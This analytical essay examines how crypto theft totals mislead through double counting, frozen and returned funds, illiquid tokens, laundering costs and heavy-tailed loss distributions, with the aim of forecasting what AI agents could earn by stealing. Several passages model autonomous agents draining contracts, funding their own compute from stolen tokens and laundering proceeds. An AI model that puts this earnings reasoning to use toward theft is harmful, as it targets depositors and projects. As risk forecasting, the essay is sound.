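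An attack recorded as a success can still lose the attacker money, as the Venus theft of September 2025 did. Rekt's *Phished Founder, Liquidated Thief* draws on an account by the victim, Kuan Sun, who runs a crypto company. Sun wrote that the attackers had been preparing since April. They took over the account of someone he had met at a conference, infected Sun's computer and replaced his wallet software with a fake version. On 2 September he approved what looked like a routine transaction, which gave them control of his holdings on Venus.

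The attackers then used 21 of their own BTCB, a token that tracks the price of bitcoin, to help pay off Sun's debts and release his tokens. The BTCB was worth more than $2 million. They left much of what they took in Venus as collateral for a new loan, which made it possible to recover those tokens. Venus stopped all activity about 20 minutes after the theft. Its token holders voted to liquidate the attackers' position, DL News' *Venus Protocol votes to liquidate attacker who stole $13m from victim* reports, and Venus seized the tokens that same day. Sun got back holdings worth $11.4 million at that day's prices, according to The Block's *Venus Protocol returns $11 million in crypto to phishing victim* (2025).

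According to Rekt, the attackers left with nothing, so they lost their own tokens and several months of work. A list that records value at the time of theft would still show $13.5 million. SlowMist linked the attack to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, so inexperience does not obviously explain the failure.

Venus suffered another attack in March 2026. The attacker used an inflated position in a token called THE to borrow about $14.9 million in other assets. Early reports described a theft of $3.7 million, but BlockSec's *Venus Thena (THE) Incident* (2026) found that both Venus and the attacker had lost money. MEXC's *Venus Protocol hacker lost $4.7M after nine months of planning* bases its figure only on activity visible on the blockchain, so the attacker may have profited elsewhere.

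Thieves can also lose money to other thieves. The security company Zellic (2025) describes an attacker who created trillions of UXLINK tokens without permission and lost more than 500 billion of them to phishing. These cases don't show how often attackers lose money. They became known because the attacks succeeded at first, and attacks that fail earlier seldom make the news.

A forecaster needs the average result of an attempt, counting the failures:

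expected earnings per attempt = chance of success × average realised value per success − average cost per attempt

At best, a list of thefts helps estimate the average value of a successful attempt. Suppose that is $2 million and each attempt costs $5,000. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the expected earnings are $195,000 per attempt. If one in a thousand succeeds, the attacker loses an average of $3,000 per attempt. Both situations could produce the same list of 100 thefts averaging $2 million, because the list doesn't show whether attackers made 1,000 attempts or 100,000.

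Dividing losses by something other than the number of attempts doesn't show how often attacks succeed. Protos cites an estimate by Pigi Finance that exploits take 3.37% of the assets in DeFi each year, excluding bridge hacks, phishing and some other kinds of loss. That figure helps depositors judge the risk of keeping money there, but it could result from a few attacks that nearly always work or from a huge number that nearly always fail.

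The gap is a particular problem for forecasts about AI agents, which may be able to attempt thefts very cheaply. An attacker breaks even when the chance of success equals the cost of an attempt divided by the average realised value of a success. If a success is worth $2 million, a human team that spends $50,000 per attempt has to succeed once in 40 tries to break even. An agent that spends $50 per attempt needs to succeed only once in 40,000. It might therefore make money from targets that human attackers sensibly ignore, but it might also try 100,000 times and find nothing. Forecasters cannot tell which outcome to expect from a record of past human successes.

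## Counting the same money more than once

Double counting means adding the same dollars to a total more than once. It makes totals too high, while unrecorded thefts make them too low, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. Double counting can happen when researchers merge lists, when several projects lose money to the same faulty code, when trackers count stolen money again as it moves, and when a report counts borrowed money as stolen. Forecasts about AI agents can add another error, because several agents can steal the same tokens in a test.

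### Duplicates in merged lists

No single list of thefts is complete, so researchers often combine several. A theft that appears on two lists is then counted twice unless someone merges the entries. After Carpentier-Desjardins and colleagues removed warnings and other unsuitable entries from their three lists, 1,672 entries remained, of which 480 were duplicates. Keeping the duplicates would have inflated the incident count by 40%.

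Duplicates are hard to spot when entries for the same theft name different victims. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) reports that a thief drained $197 million from the lending project Euler in March 2023. Protos' *Balancer exploit drains $129M in DeFi disaster* notes that $11 million disappeared from pools at Balancer, a DeFi exchange, in the same hack. A merged list with one entry for Euler and another for Balancer would probably count that $11 million twice.

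Dates and amounts can differ too. One list might enter the LuBian theft under 2020, and another under 2025, when Arkham disclosed it, and value it at a much higher bitcoin price. Copying a single list twice can also lead to double counting. On 3 November 2025, SlowMist listed a loss of $116.6 million at Balancer. A day later, it listed the loss as $128.64 million, and the list still had 1,959 events. SlowMist had updated the entry, but a program that finds duplicates by looking for identical amounts would treat the two versions as separate thefts.

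Matching entries by name alone can undercount thefts. Balancer also lost $2 million to a different flaw in August 2023, so merging every entry called "Balancer" would delete a real theft. Matching by transaction works better, because two entries that cite the same blockchain transaction describe the same event, even if the lists use different names for it.

### Balancer and its forks

The theft of 3 November 2025 is harder to count because it hit several projects at once. CertiK's *Balancer Incident Analysis* traces it to a rounding error in one type of Balancer pool. The attacker repeated tiny trades until the error was large enough to distort the pool's prices. Anyone can reuse Balancer's published code, and projects that do so, called forks, had the same error if they had copied the faulty code.

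CertiK divides the initial loss as follows:

| Project | Loss |
|---|---|
| Balancer | $113 million |
| BEX, a fork on the Berachain blockchain | $12.4 million |
| Beets, a fork on the Sonic blockchain | $3.8 million |
| Sum | $129.2 million |

Other published totals range from about $80 million to $130 million, partly because they cover different projects. The lowest, in Bankless' *Balancer exploit fallout*, is an early figure for Balancer alone, with the forks listed separately. OpenZeppelin (2025), a security company, gives more than $120 million for Balancer and its forks together. Crowdfund Insider's *SlowMist Analyzes Decentralized AMM Protocol Balancer’s $120M Hack* reports that SlowMist's later analysis put the combined loss at about $120 million. SlowMist's own list had shown a higher figure. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) puts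 the loss at more than $100 million.

The labels on these totals can mislead. Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation*, describe $128.64 million as drained from Balancer's contracts. The Block's *Berachain halts network to conduct emergency hard fork* cites almost the same figure from PeckShield, but for Balancer and its forks combined. The $128.64 million therefore almost certainly includes the forks. A researcher who took it as Balancer's own loss and added CertiK's figures for the forks would get:

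$128.64 million + $12.4 million + $3.8 million ≈ $144.8 million

That is about 13% too high. The number of blockchains doesn't help determine what a total covers, because Barda and colleagues count six and Trail of Bits counts nine.

Trackers could reasonably count the theft as one incident or as three. The total is the same either way, but the average loss is $129.2 million if they count one and $43.1 million if they count three. DefiLlama listed 27 forks of this version of Balancer, so a single mistake could in principle have produced 28 incidents. A forecaster needs the loss per flaw when estimating how many flaws an agent will find, and the loss per project when estimating how many projects it will rob. Multiplying the number of projects by the loss per flaw would count the forks' money repeatedly.

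Even the loss from a single flaw can be more than its finder took. Rekt's *Balancer* reports that a white hat, a hacker who takes tokens to protect them, rescued the money from BEX. Subtracting that money from CertiK's total leaves at most about $117 million for the attacker.

Responses to the Balancer theft can look like additional incidents. Elem and Talmon discuss StakeWise's recovery of $20.7 million and Gnosis Chain's recovery of $9.4 million as separate cases, which suits a study of emergency interventions because different groups made the decisions. Both amounts were part of the money stolen from Balancer, so adding either to the theft's total would count it twice.

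### What error remains after merging

Carpentier-Desjardins and colleagues identified duplicates by hand. One of them read the event summaries and followed the linked sources, and then all four reviewed the dataset together. They describe no formal rule for matching entries, so another team might merge slightly different ones. They also checked the amounts for 50 randomly chosen events against other sources, and 47 agreed. With a sample that small, the true share of wrong amounts could plausibly be from 1% to 17%. This check also cannot detect duplicates, because a duplicate entry can still have the right amount.

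The error from a missed duplicate depends on the size of the theft. In their data, the median theft was about $354,000 and the total was $29.5 billion. Missing 480 duplicates of median size would have added $170 million, or 0.6%, to the total. A second entry for the largest theft, at $3.6 billion, would have added 12%. Large thefts also attract more coverage, so they appear on more lists. A researcher with limited time should check the largest entries by hand.

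Another approach is to use only one source. Beyer (2026), in *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security*, took 242 entries from the news site Rekt and kept 218 after excluding exit scams, editorial pieces and entries without a usable amount. This avoids duplicates between lists, though Beyer notes that publications disagree about what counts as a distinct incident. It also leaves out many small thefts. Beyer has only 59 incidents for 2025, whereas TRM Labs has nearly 150, yet those 59 add up to $2.36 billion, or 87% of DefiLlama's total for the year. The omissions may therefore be acceptable when estimating a dollar total, but probably not when estimating how often attacks of a given size succeed.

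Careful datasets can still mislead a reader who adds up their categories. Elem and Talmon sort 705 incidents into four groups:

| Group | Incidents | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Economic collapses | 10 | $61.80 billion |
| Other losses that emergency measures could not have stopped | 94 | $7.41 billion |
| Exploits that emergency measures might have limited | 601 | $9.60 billion |
| Exploits in which someone used such measures | 130 | $7.51 billion |

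The last group is part of the one above it, so adding all four rows gives 835 incidents and counts $7.51 billion twice. Elem and Talmon verified the details of 52 cases, about 7% of the incidents, by hand against several databases and official accounts, so errors in the rest would be harder to notice.

### Theft, laundering and illicit inflows

The same dollars can also appear in different statistics. Chainalysis estimated that in 2025 thieves stole $3.41 billion, illicit addresses received at least $154 billion (Torpey, *Illicit Crypto Flows Climbed to $154 Billion in 2025*), and criminals laundered more than $82 billion (Bloomberg Government, *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime*, 2026). These figures add up to about $239 billion, but the total isn't useful because all three can include the same stolen money.

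Suppose a thief steals $10 million into one address, moves it to a second and then sends it to a laundering service's address. If a tracker has labelled all three addresses illicit and adds up everything they receive, it records $30 million of illicit inflows. It also records $10 million of theft and $10 million of laundering. Adding the three totals gives $50 million, five times what the victim lost.

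Trackers try to limit double counting. TRM Labs leaves out laundering and transfers that appear to stay within a single entity. Its estimate of $158 billion in illicit volume for 2025 already includes the $2.87 billion it counts as hacks, so adding the two would count the hacks twice. BlockSec acknowledges in its *2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) that transfers among related illicit addresses may inflate its figures. It reduces the problem for hacks by counting individual attacks.

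An address can also belong to more than one category. BlockSec gives the example of Lazarus, the North Korean group, whose addresses can count under both hacking and sanctions. Fortune reports that Chainalysis attributes about 59% of the money stolen in 2025 to North Korea, so roughly $2 billion could appear under both headings. BlockSec assigns each address a main category where it can, but says some overlap is unavoidable.

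The broadest category in Chainalysis's *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* poses a similar problem. It accounts for $10.8 billion of the $40.9 billion that illicit addresses received in 2024, and it includes both people who commit crimes such as hacking and services that launder the proceeds. Outsiders cannot easily work out how much of the laundering total repeats money counted elsewhere. A Chainalysis spokesperson declined to explain the company's methodology in detail to Reuters, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

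Basing an earnings forecast on total illicit inflows instead of thefts would be a much larger mistake than counting a few thefts twice. One per cent of the $154 billion in illicit inflows for 2025 is $1.54 billion, about 45 times the $34 million that the same share of Chainalysis's theft total gives. Much of the $154 billion went to organisations under sanctions, whose revenue reflects how much business they did in crypto and has little to do with how much an agent could steal.

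### Borrowed money reported as stolen

Some thefts involve far more money than anyone loses. A flash loan provides tokens without collateral, but the borrower must repay them within the same blockchain transaction, or the whole transaction is cancelled, including the loan. Attackers use flash loans because a large sum, even if held only briefly, can move a price that a faulty contract relies on.

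An attacker might borrow $100 million, use it to take $3 million from a lending pool, and repay the loan with a $50,000 fee. The theft is $3 million, and the attacker has $2.95 million left before other costs. A news report might call this a "$100 million flash loan attack". A list that copied that number would count the repaid loan as stolen money and report about 33 times the amount stolen.

Comparing the reported loss with the amount the victim's contracts held will often expose the mistake, because a pool holding $5 million cannot lose $100 million. Beyer makes a similar correction when an entry gives a project's total deposits or the market value of its token instead of the amount stolen. A large figure can still be correct, though. The five incidents Beyer classifies as flash loan attacks caused $266 million in losses, an average of $53 million each.

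Ordinary loans can cause the same confusion, as when early reports of the September 2025 Venus theft ignored the victim's debts.

### Adding up what several agents steal

Simulated revenue is the dollar value an AI agent extracts in a test on a copy of a blockchain. Some tests use contracts that people have already stolen from. If people stole $5 million from a contract and an agent repeats the theft in a test, adding the simulated revenue to the real theft gives $10 million, although the contract lost only $5 million. The test shows that the agent could have carried out a theft that was already counted. If the agent extracts $6 million, only the extra $1 million is not already counted.

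The same problem arises when a forecaster adds up the results of several agents. Suppose three agents each attack the same five contracts, and each agent starts with fresh copies that still contain all the tokens. A successful attack takes everything the contract holds.

| Contract | Tokens held | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Fastest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.0 million | Drains it | Drains it | Drains it | C |
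| 2 | $2.0 million | Drains it | Drains it | Fails | A |
| 3 | $1.0 million | Drains it | Fails | Drains it | A |
| 4 | $0.6 million | Fails | Drains it | Fails | B |
| 5 | $0.4 million | Fails | Fails | Fails | None |

Agent A's haul is $7.0 million, B's is $6.6 million and C's is $5.0 million. Together that makes $18.6 million, more than twice the $8.0 million that all five contracts hold. Counting each drained contract once gives:

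$4.0 million + $2.0 million + $1.0 million + $0.6 million = $7.6 million

On a real blockchain, the three agents could take at most $7.6 million between them, assuming nobody puts new money into the contracts. If only the fastest agent gets paid for each contract, A makes $3.0 million, B makes $0.6 million and C makes $4.0 million. C took the least in the test but earns the most here because it reaches the richest contract first. B earns less than a tenth of what it took in the test. Human attackers could reduce all three figures by reaching the contracts before the agents do.

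Copies of one agent need the same treatment. If 100 copies of A all drain the same three contracts, their test results add up to $700 million, but the contracts still hold only $7.0 million. In practice, copies may succeed on different attempts, so running more of them can increase the real total. If each of n copies has an independent chance p of draining a contract that holds V dollars, their expected combined take is:

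V × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

If ten copies of an agent each have a 20% chance of draining a contract worth $1 million, their expected combined haul is about $893,000, because the contract can be drained only once. Adding up each copy's expected haul would give $2 million. The $893,000 figure assumes that the copies' chances are independent. The true figure is probably lower, because copies of the same model tend to miss the same flaws.

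## What stolen tokens are worth to the thief

Stolen tokens can have three dollar values. Most theft totals use value at theft, which is based on the market price at the time. The victim's final loss is what the owner, or whoever compensates the owner, never gets back. Realised value is what the thief can spend, so an AI agent would pay its computing bills from this amount.

A token's value at theft can soon differ from both the thief's proceeds and the victim's loss. On 6 September 2026, attackers took about 4,000 bitcoin from the reserve of Liquid Network, a system that exchanges and traders use to move bitcoin faster than the main Bitcoin blockchain allows. TRM Labs' *2026's Biggest Hack To Date* (2026) values the stolen bitcoin at $319 million. The attackers, who called themselves white hats, returned about 3,400 bitcoin the next day, after the operators had fixed the flaw, and kept 598.5,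 apparently as a reward. That left the reserve about 603 bitcoin short of the estimated 4,200 tokens it was supposed to back. A tracker using value at theft would record $319 million, but the attackers' proceeds and the shortfall were each about $47 million.

### A formula for realised value

For a single kind of token, the calculation is:

realised value = (Q − F − R) × P × (1 − s) × (1 − c)

Q is the number of tokens taken, F is the number that issuers or authorities freeze or seize, and R is the number the thief returns. P is the market price on the day of the sale, which may be long after the theft. Selling the tokens pushes the price down, and s is the share of P lost as a result. The thief spends a share c of the proceeds on laundering.

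Suppose a thief takes 1 million tokens priced at $10, so that a tracker records $10 million. An issuer freezes 200,000 of them, and the thief returns 100,000 in a settlement. The price then falls to $8, the sale pushes it down enough to cost the thief 15%, and laundering takes 20% of the proceeds:

700,000 × $8 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ $3.8 million

None of these reductions is extreme, yet together they remove 62% of the recorded value.

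The terms also affect each other. A slower sale moves the price less but leaves more time for the price to fall or for someone to freeze the tokens. Tokens the thief still holds have no realised value yet, so any estimate needs a date.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves moved tokens out of Binance's wallets, mostly within about 20 minutes. US authorities attribute the theft to North Korea. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* (2026) values the tokens at $6.36 billion, while The Block (2026) gives $6.34 billion. Elliptic's figure is $6.43 billion, according to The Block's *Elliptic says Binance hackers swapped stolen tokens for $124M in bitcoin* (2026). Differences this small could come from the prices each firm used. EconoTimes' *TRM Labs Links $6.3 Billion Binance Theft to North Korea-Linked Hackers* (2026) reports that TRM Labs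 valued the same transfers at $6.23 billion a day later.

Estimates of the frozen amount range from $2.7 billion (TRM Labs) to about $3 billion (Binance). Nearly all of TRM Labs' figure is stablecoins, which their issuers can block. IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* puts the stablecoins at $2.67 billion. For both firms, the frozen amount plus what the thieves still held is less than the amount stolen. The second Elliptic row comes from an update in The Block's *Binance hack laundering ramps up as $149 million in bitcoin mixed* (2026).

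| Source | Stolen | Frozen | Held by thieves | Unaccounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM Labs, 30 October | $6.36 billion | $2.7 billion | $2.4 billion | $1.26 billion |
| Elliptic, 6 November | $6.43 billion | $2.85 billion | $3.11 billion | $0.47 billion |
| Elliptic, 20 November | $6.43 billion | $2.85 billion | $2.35 billion | $1.23 billion |

Tokens missing from TRM Labs' $2.4 billion total plausibly explain most of the gap in its figures. The total covers only ether and bitcoin (more than 420,000 ETH and 18,270 BTC). UA.News' *Where Did Binance's $6.3 Billion Go* (2026) lists another $296 million taken on the XRP Ledger and nearly $96 million on Solana, two other blockchains. The thieves also seem to have had more ether than TRM Labs first found. CoinGape's *Binance Hacker Launders $136.8M in ETH via THORChain* (2026) puts their holdings at 602,402 ETH, and the extra 182,000 or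 so would have been worth roughly $400 million in late October.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Gap in TRM Labs' figures | $1.26 billion |
| Fall in prices by 30 October | −$0.13 billion |
| Tokens on the XRP Ledger and Solana | −$0.39 billion |
| Ether in the later count | −$0.40 billion |
| Additional frozen tokens in Elliptic's count | −$0.15 billion |
| Still unexplained | $0.19 billion |

This estimate is rough, because some of the tokens on those two blockchains may have been stablecoins that issuers froze. But Elliptic's figures for 6 November lead to a similar answer. Bitcoin fell 5.9% in the week after the theft. If all the unfrozen stolen tokens fell by as much, that would explain about $210 million of the $470 million gap, leaving about $260 million unexplained.

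The thieves' hurry to get out of stablecoins may account for some of the rest. Hindustan Times' *North Korea behind $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft* quotes TRM Labs as saying that the thieves sold some stablecoins to trading firms and borrowed ether against others. A thief who pledges $100 million in stablecoins, borrows $75 million in ether and never repays it gives up $25 million, which is then neither frozen nor in the thief's wallets. Stolen money can also be counted twice. If an issuer freezes stablecoins after a trading firm has bought them, the same money appears both as frozen stablecoins and as the thief's ether.

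Treating the unexplained money as spent would be a mistake. Elliptic estimated on 6 November that the thieves had cashed out a negligible amount, and two weeks later it still thought the amount was very small, although the value of their holdings had fallen by $760 million in that time. Lower prices probably explain much of this fall. The 18,270 bitcoin were worth $1.47 billion when the thieves took them. At around $64,500 per coin, the price implied by Elliptic's later figures, they were worth about $1.18 billion, a loss of about $290 million without any sale.

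Figures in legal announcements are also easy to misread. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) says that the government had helped to freeze, seize or return over $2.9 billion by 23 November. It also describes a lawsuit to forfeit over $1.1 billion, but the authorities had already immobilised those assets, so adding the two figures would count the money twice. Binance also obtained a $6.5 billion freezing order against the attackers from a court in Abu Dhabi, but this does not mean that anyone had secured $6.5 billion.

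The stolen tokens were worth about $6.4 billion when they were taken, but by late November the thieves had cashed out very little. At 20 November prices, they could still get up to about $2.35 billion, before laundering costs. Binance stood to lose roughly $3.4 billion if it recovered all the frozen money, and more if it did not. It covered customers' balances from its own funds, so customers ultimately lost nothing.

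### Why some thieves lose more to freezes than others

The Block attributes the large amount frozen after the Binance theft to the share of stablecoins among the stolen tokens. Tether, which issues USDT, froze about 1.57 billion of its tokens, and Circle froze about 800 million USDC. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer to freeze them, though the people who run a blockchain can sometimes intervene. The security council of Arbitrum, a blockchain that extends Ethereum, froze 8,426 of the ether stolen from Binance.

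Other thefts had very different results:

| Theft | Value | Frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binance, October 2026 | $6.34 billion | $2.7 billion to $3 billion | 43% to 47% |
| Kelp DAO, April 2026 | $292 million | $71 million | 24% |
| BNB bridge, October 2022 | $100 million | $7 million | 7% |
| Bybit, February 2025 | $1.4 billion | $54 million | 4% |
| Bitget, September 2026 | $388 million | $0.3 million | 0.1% |

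Hacken (2026) gives the Kelp DAO figures, and MPost's *Bybit Reports Majority Of $1.4B In Stolen Funds Remain Traceable* (2025) gives Bybit's frozen share. The Bybit thieves took ether, and the Bitget thieves took mostly ether and XRP. A forecaster who assumed from the Binance case that an agent would lose half of what it stole to freezes would greatly underestimate how much an agent that stole ether would keep.

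A freeze can be small relative to the whole theft and still exceed what the thief cashes out. Blockworks' *Security firms track FTX exploiter through Bitcoin mixer* describes the theft from FTX, an exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Tether froze about $31 million of the stolen funds almost immediately, and the thief lost more by selling in haste. Elliptic estimated that more than $4 million later reached exchanges where the thief could turn it into ordinary money. Most of the remaining ether then sat untouched for months.

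Returning funds to victims also reduces the thief's share. Of the $4.04 billion that Global Ledger counted as stolen in 2025, about 7%, or roughly $280 million, went back to victims. An agent's operator might return part of the stolen funds in exchange for keeping the rest, as the Liquid Network attackers seem to have tried to do. The remaining funds may then be easier to spend, but only if the victim really accepts the deal.

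### Compensation does not take money from the thief

Hacken's accounts for the third quarter of 2026 separate what happened to victims from what happened to thieves. They divide $1.18 billion in gross losses as follows:

| Outcome | Amount |
|---|---|
| Returned or reversed | $387 million |
| Covered by operators, but kept by attackers | $410 million |
| Neither recovered nor covered | $384 million |

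The first row includes the thefts from Liquid Network and from Tectonic, a DeFi lending project. It is the only one of the three that reduces what the thieves could keep:

$410 million + $384 million = $794 million

Customers' uncompensated losses were at most $384 million, less than half of the total stolen. The operators covered the other $410 million, which did not reduce what the attackers gained. The $388 million theft from the exchange Bitget that September probably accounts for most of the $410 million.

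Subtracting every repaid loss from the gross figure would give $384 million and underestimate the thieves' possible proceeds by about half, while using the gross figure would overestimate them by about 49%. Even $794 million is an upper limit, because it doesn't deduct any losses from falling prices, selling costs or laundering fees.

CertiK also publishes totals after recoveries. For October 2026, it subtracted $3.03 billion that was frozen or returned, mostly from the Binance theft, leaving $3.47 billion, Frances reports. This net total is closer than the gross total to what the thieves could use, but it excludes frozen funds as if they will never be released, and it doesn't measure whether anyone can sell the rest.

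### Prices after the theft

A thief who keeps stolen tokens is also speculating on their price. In 2016 a hacker took 119,754 bitcoin, then worth about $71 million, from the exchange Bitfinex. When US authorities seized more than 94,000 of them in February 2022, prosecutors valued those coins at over $3.6 billion, because the price of a bitcoin had risen about 65-fold. LuBian's coins also rose in value, from $3.5 billion to about $15 billion.

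Neither amount measures what a thief earned. The Bitfinex hacker lost most of the coins to the seizure, when they had become extremely valuable. Using the later price in a 2016 theft total would also make that year's thieves look far more successful than they were, because the increase came from the bitcoin market, and anyone who held bitcoin over the same years would have had the same percentage gain.

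Prices can also fall quickly. Ether fell 26.7% in the month after the Bybit theft, according to Frances. SUI, the main token of the Sui blockchain, fell 34.6% in the month after thieves robbed Cetus, the largest decentralised exchange on Sui. A thief who kept $10 million in SUI for that month would have had about $6.5 million at the end of it.

The thefts were only part of the reason for the falls. Bitcoin was down 12.4% a month after the Bybit theft, a period that included worries about US tariffs. It also fell in the month after the Cetus theft. But a theft may also make people want to sell tokens closely tied to the victim.

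A forecaster can allow for price changes after a theft without predicting the crypto market. For bitcoin, the price at the time of the theft is a reasonable starting guess for the price a few weeks later, with a wide margin of error in both directions. For the token of a small project that an agent has just robbed, the starting guess should be lower than the price at the time of the theft.

### Tokens that cannot be sold at the quoted price

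The price of a token on a website is roughly what someone would pay for a small amount. It does not tell a thief what a huge amount would fetch. Many DeFi exchanges set prices with pools that hold two assets and keep the product of the two quantities constant. Suppose a pool holds T tokens and D dollars, so the quoted price is D ÷ T. Leaving out fees, someone who sells q tokens to the pool receives:

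D × q ÷ (T + q)

At the quoted price those tokens would be worth q × D ÷ T, so the seller gets a fraction T ÷ (T + q) of their quoted value. Selling as many tokens as the pool already holds brings in half their quoted value. If the pool holds 10 million tokens and $1 million, the quoted price is 10 cents. A thief who sells 90 million tokens into that pool gets $900,000, although the tokens would be worth $9 million at the quoted price. However many tokens the thief sells, the proceeds can't exceed the $1 million in the pool.

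This matters most when the attacker creates new tokens, because there can be far more of them than the market has ever absorbed. In October 2022, an attacker extracted 2 million BNB, which Forkast values at $572 million, from a bridge belonging to BNB Chain, a blockchain associated with Binance. The attacker swapped the BNB for other assets and tried to move these to other blockchains, but the operators halted BNB Chain after about $100 million had left. Fortune (2022) gave an initial estimate of $100 million to $110 million, of which about $7 million had been frozen. By Forkast's figures, the attacker got away with at most about $93 million, or 16% of the quoted value. Both the halt and the difficulty of selling so many tokens limited the proceeds.

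In May 2024 an attacker created 5 billion GALA, the token of the video game company Gala Games, worth about $200 million at the quoted price. Before the company blocked the attacker's address, the attacker sold roughly 600 million of them for about $22 million, and later returned the proceeds. A tracker could reasonably record this theft as $200 million or $22 million, but the attacker kept almost nothing.

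A thief may also sell only part of a haul. Bitcoinist's *Exploit Wallet Converts Stolen Tokens Into 18,510 ETH And 1,548 BNB* describes an attacker who sold stolen tokens called H for ether and BNB worth nearly $32 million. The attacker still had 111 million H, worth about $14 million at the quoted price. The two amounts add up to about $46 million, but the attacker had received only the $32 million, and selling more H would probably push the price down further.

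Newly created tokens are sometimes easy to turn into money. The Liquid Network attackers made about 4,000 tokens with no bitcoin behind them, and the network exchanged them for real bitcoin at face value. It took 36 minutes, and there was no market price to push down. At Kelp DAO, the thieves obtained about 116,500 unbacked tokens and used them as collateral to borrow ether from Aave, a lending project. Hacken puts the amount extracted at about $292 million. That figure may be the quoted value of the tokens rather than the amount borrowed, which would be somewhat smaller because lenders normally advance less than their collateral is worth.

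The number of tokens an attacker can create is not enough to estimate what they are worth to the attacker. A forecaster also needs to know how much real money is held in the pools, lenders and reserves that would accept them. An estimate based on that money would have been much lower than quantity times price for the BNB and Gala thefts, and the same for Liquid Network.

### Delays and laundering costs

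Laundering hides where stolen money came from so that the thief can spend it. Aggregate evidence is better on how long laundering takes than on what it costs. Global Ledger timed 255 thefts from 2025 and found that thieves took an average of 9.3 days to send the last of the money to an exchange, a similar service or a mixer, which pools different people's tokens to obscure their origin. The average rose from about 8 days in the first half of the year to 10.6 in the second.

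The average makes laundering look faster than it is. The last deposit came in under 29 days in 50.4% of the thefts and after more than a month in another 5.8%. In the remaining 44% or so, the thieves apparently had not finished, so there is no final date to include in the average. Global Ledger also estimates that about half the money stolen in 2025 was still unspent. And it stopped tracing money once it was deposited at a mixer, so the thief may still have had to wait before spending any of it.

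Even a well-organised group can take a long time to launder what it stole. CoinGape reports that the Bitget thieves began laundering their bitcoin in November, about six weeks after the theft, and moved $161 million over 11 days. The Binance thieves used more than 20,000 wallets and 65,000 transactions in the first eight days after the theft, according to Elliptic, which concluded that software was doing this work but saw no sign of an AI agent making decisions. The cost of laundering therefore includes labour or software as well as brokers' charges, and the stolen funds can change in price or be frozen at any point in the process.

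Without good data on fees, a forecaster should give a range for c in the formula. If a thief can sell tokens for $1 million, laundering costs of 10% leave $900,000 and costs of 40% leave $600,000. Whether the tokens have a buyer makes a larger difference to what the thief keeps.

The delay may hurt a small agent more than the fee. A state-backed group can leave stolen tokens untouched for a year, while an agent that rents its own server needs money when the bill arrives. It might sell at a poor price to get cash quickly, or run out of money while holding tokens that look valuable on a tracker's list.

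### Which valuation to use

Value at theft is the right measure of how much money a weakness exposed, or of whether attackers are reaching larger targets than before. It is also the easiest of the three measures for outsiders to check. For newly created tokens, though, the quoted value exaggerates exposure, so the real assets the attacker could reach are a better measure.

The victim's final loss is a useful measure for an insurer, a depositor or a regulator, as long as they say whose loss they mean. After the Binance theft, a depositor's loss would be zero and the exchange's would be in the billions.

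Forecasts of an agent's earnings should use realised value, and no single discount will convert trackers' totals into it. Before laundering costs, the thieves could keep at most about 15% of the value at theft for Liquid Network, 37% for Binance at the prices of 20 November, and nearly all of it for Bitget, apart from changes in price. A forecaster must base the discount on the kind of tokens the agent would take. For ether from a lending pool, the price at theft minus a range of laundering costs is a reasonable estimate. For a small project's own token, the estimate should start with how much buyers would pay for the whole haul.

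## How a few huge thefts distort averages and trends

To forecast an agent's earnings from theft, a forecaster needs to know the likely size of the thefts as well as the share the agent could keep. One huge theft can distort the obvious estimate of that size, the average of past thefts. On 29 October 2026 the incidents on DefiLlama's list averaged $7.4 million. Two days later the average was $26.9 million, because the list now included the theft from Binance.

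The sizes of crypto thefts are heavy-tailed, meaning a few very large thefts make up much of the total amount stolen. Averages and trends therefore depend heavily on whether one of those thefts falls in the period measured.

### What a heavy tail does to an average

The simplest model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. If m is the smallest loss it covers, the chance that a loss exceeds x is:

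P(loss above x) = (m ÷ x)^α, for x of at least m

The exponent α is the tail index. When α is 2, a loss above $10 million is a hundredth as likely as one above $1 million. When α is 1, it is a tenth as likely, so a lower α means more huge losses. The mean and median are:

mean = α × m ÷ (α − 1), if α is above 1

median = m × 2^(1/α)

This table uses a smallest loss of $100,000.

| | α = 3 | α = 1.1 |
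|---|---|---|
| Median | $126,000 | $188,000 |
| Mean | $150,000 | $1,100,000 |
| Share of the total from the largest 1% of thefts | 5% | 66% |

Lowering α from 3 to 1.1 raises the median by half and the mean more than sevenfold. When α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. Any real list of thefts still has a finite average, but that average tends to rise as the list gets longer, because a longer list is more likely to include a theft far larger than all the others.

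### Concentration in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the three largest thefts made up 69% of all losses from services, according to Chainalysis's analysis in Asia Times. The largest, from Bybit, was more than 1,000 times the median, a ratio that no earlier year had reached. Bybit lost $1.5 billion, so the median theft was under $1.5 million. The median presumably leaves out personal wallets, where the average loss was far smaller.

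Fortune reports that three hacks accounted for more than two thirds of all stolen funds, but Chainalysis's 69% is their share of losses from services only. The three hacks took about $1.86 billion, or 55% of everything Chainalysis counted as stolen that year.

The concentration was greater in 2026. Frances, using DefiLlama's data, puts the total stolen from January to October at $8.74 billion. The Binance theft accounts for $6.36 billion of that, or 73%. The next four thefts (Bitget, Liquid Network, Drift and Kelp DAO) add about $1.3 billion. That leaves roughly $1.1 billion for the other 320 incidents, an average of $3.4 million. Ordinary weeks add little to the total. Between DefiLlama's updates of 17 and 28 November, the list grew by 21 incidents but only $40 million.

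A few huge thefts distort averages even in data pooled over several years. In Beyer's set of 218 thefts from 2022 to March 2026, the eight largest account for 50.6% of the losses and the twenty largest for 71.4%. Elem and Talmon attribute about 80% of the losses from 601 exploits to fewer than 50 of them.

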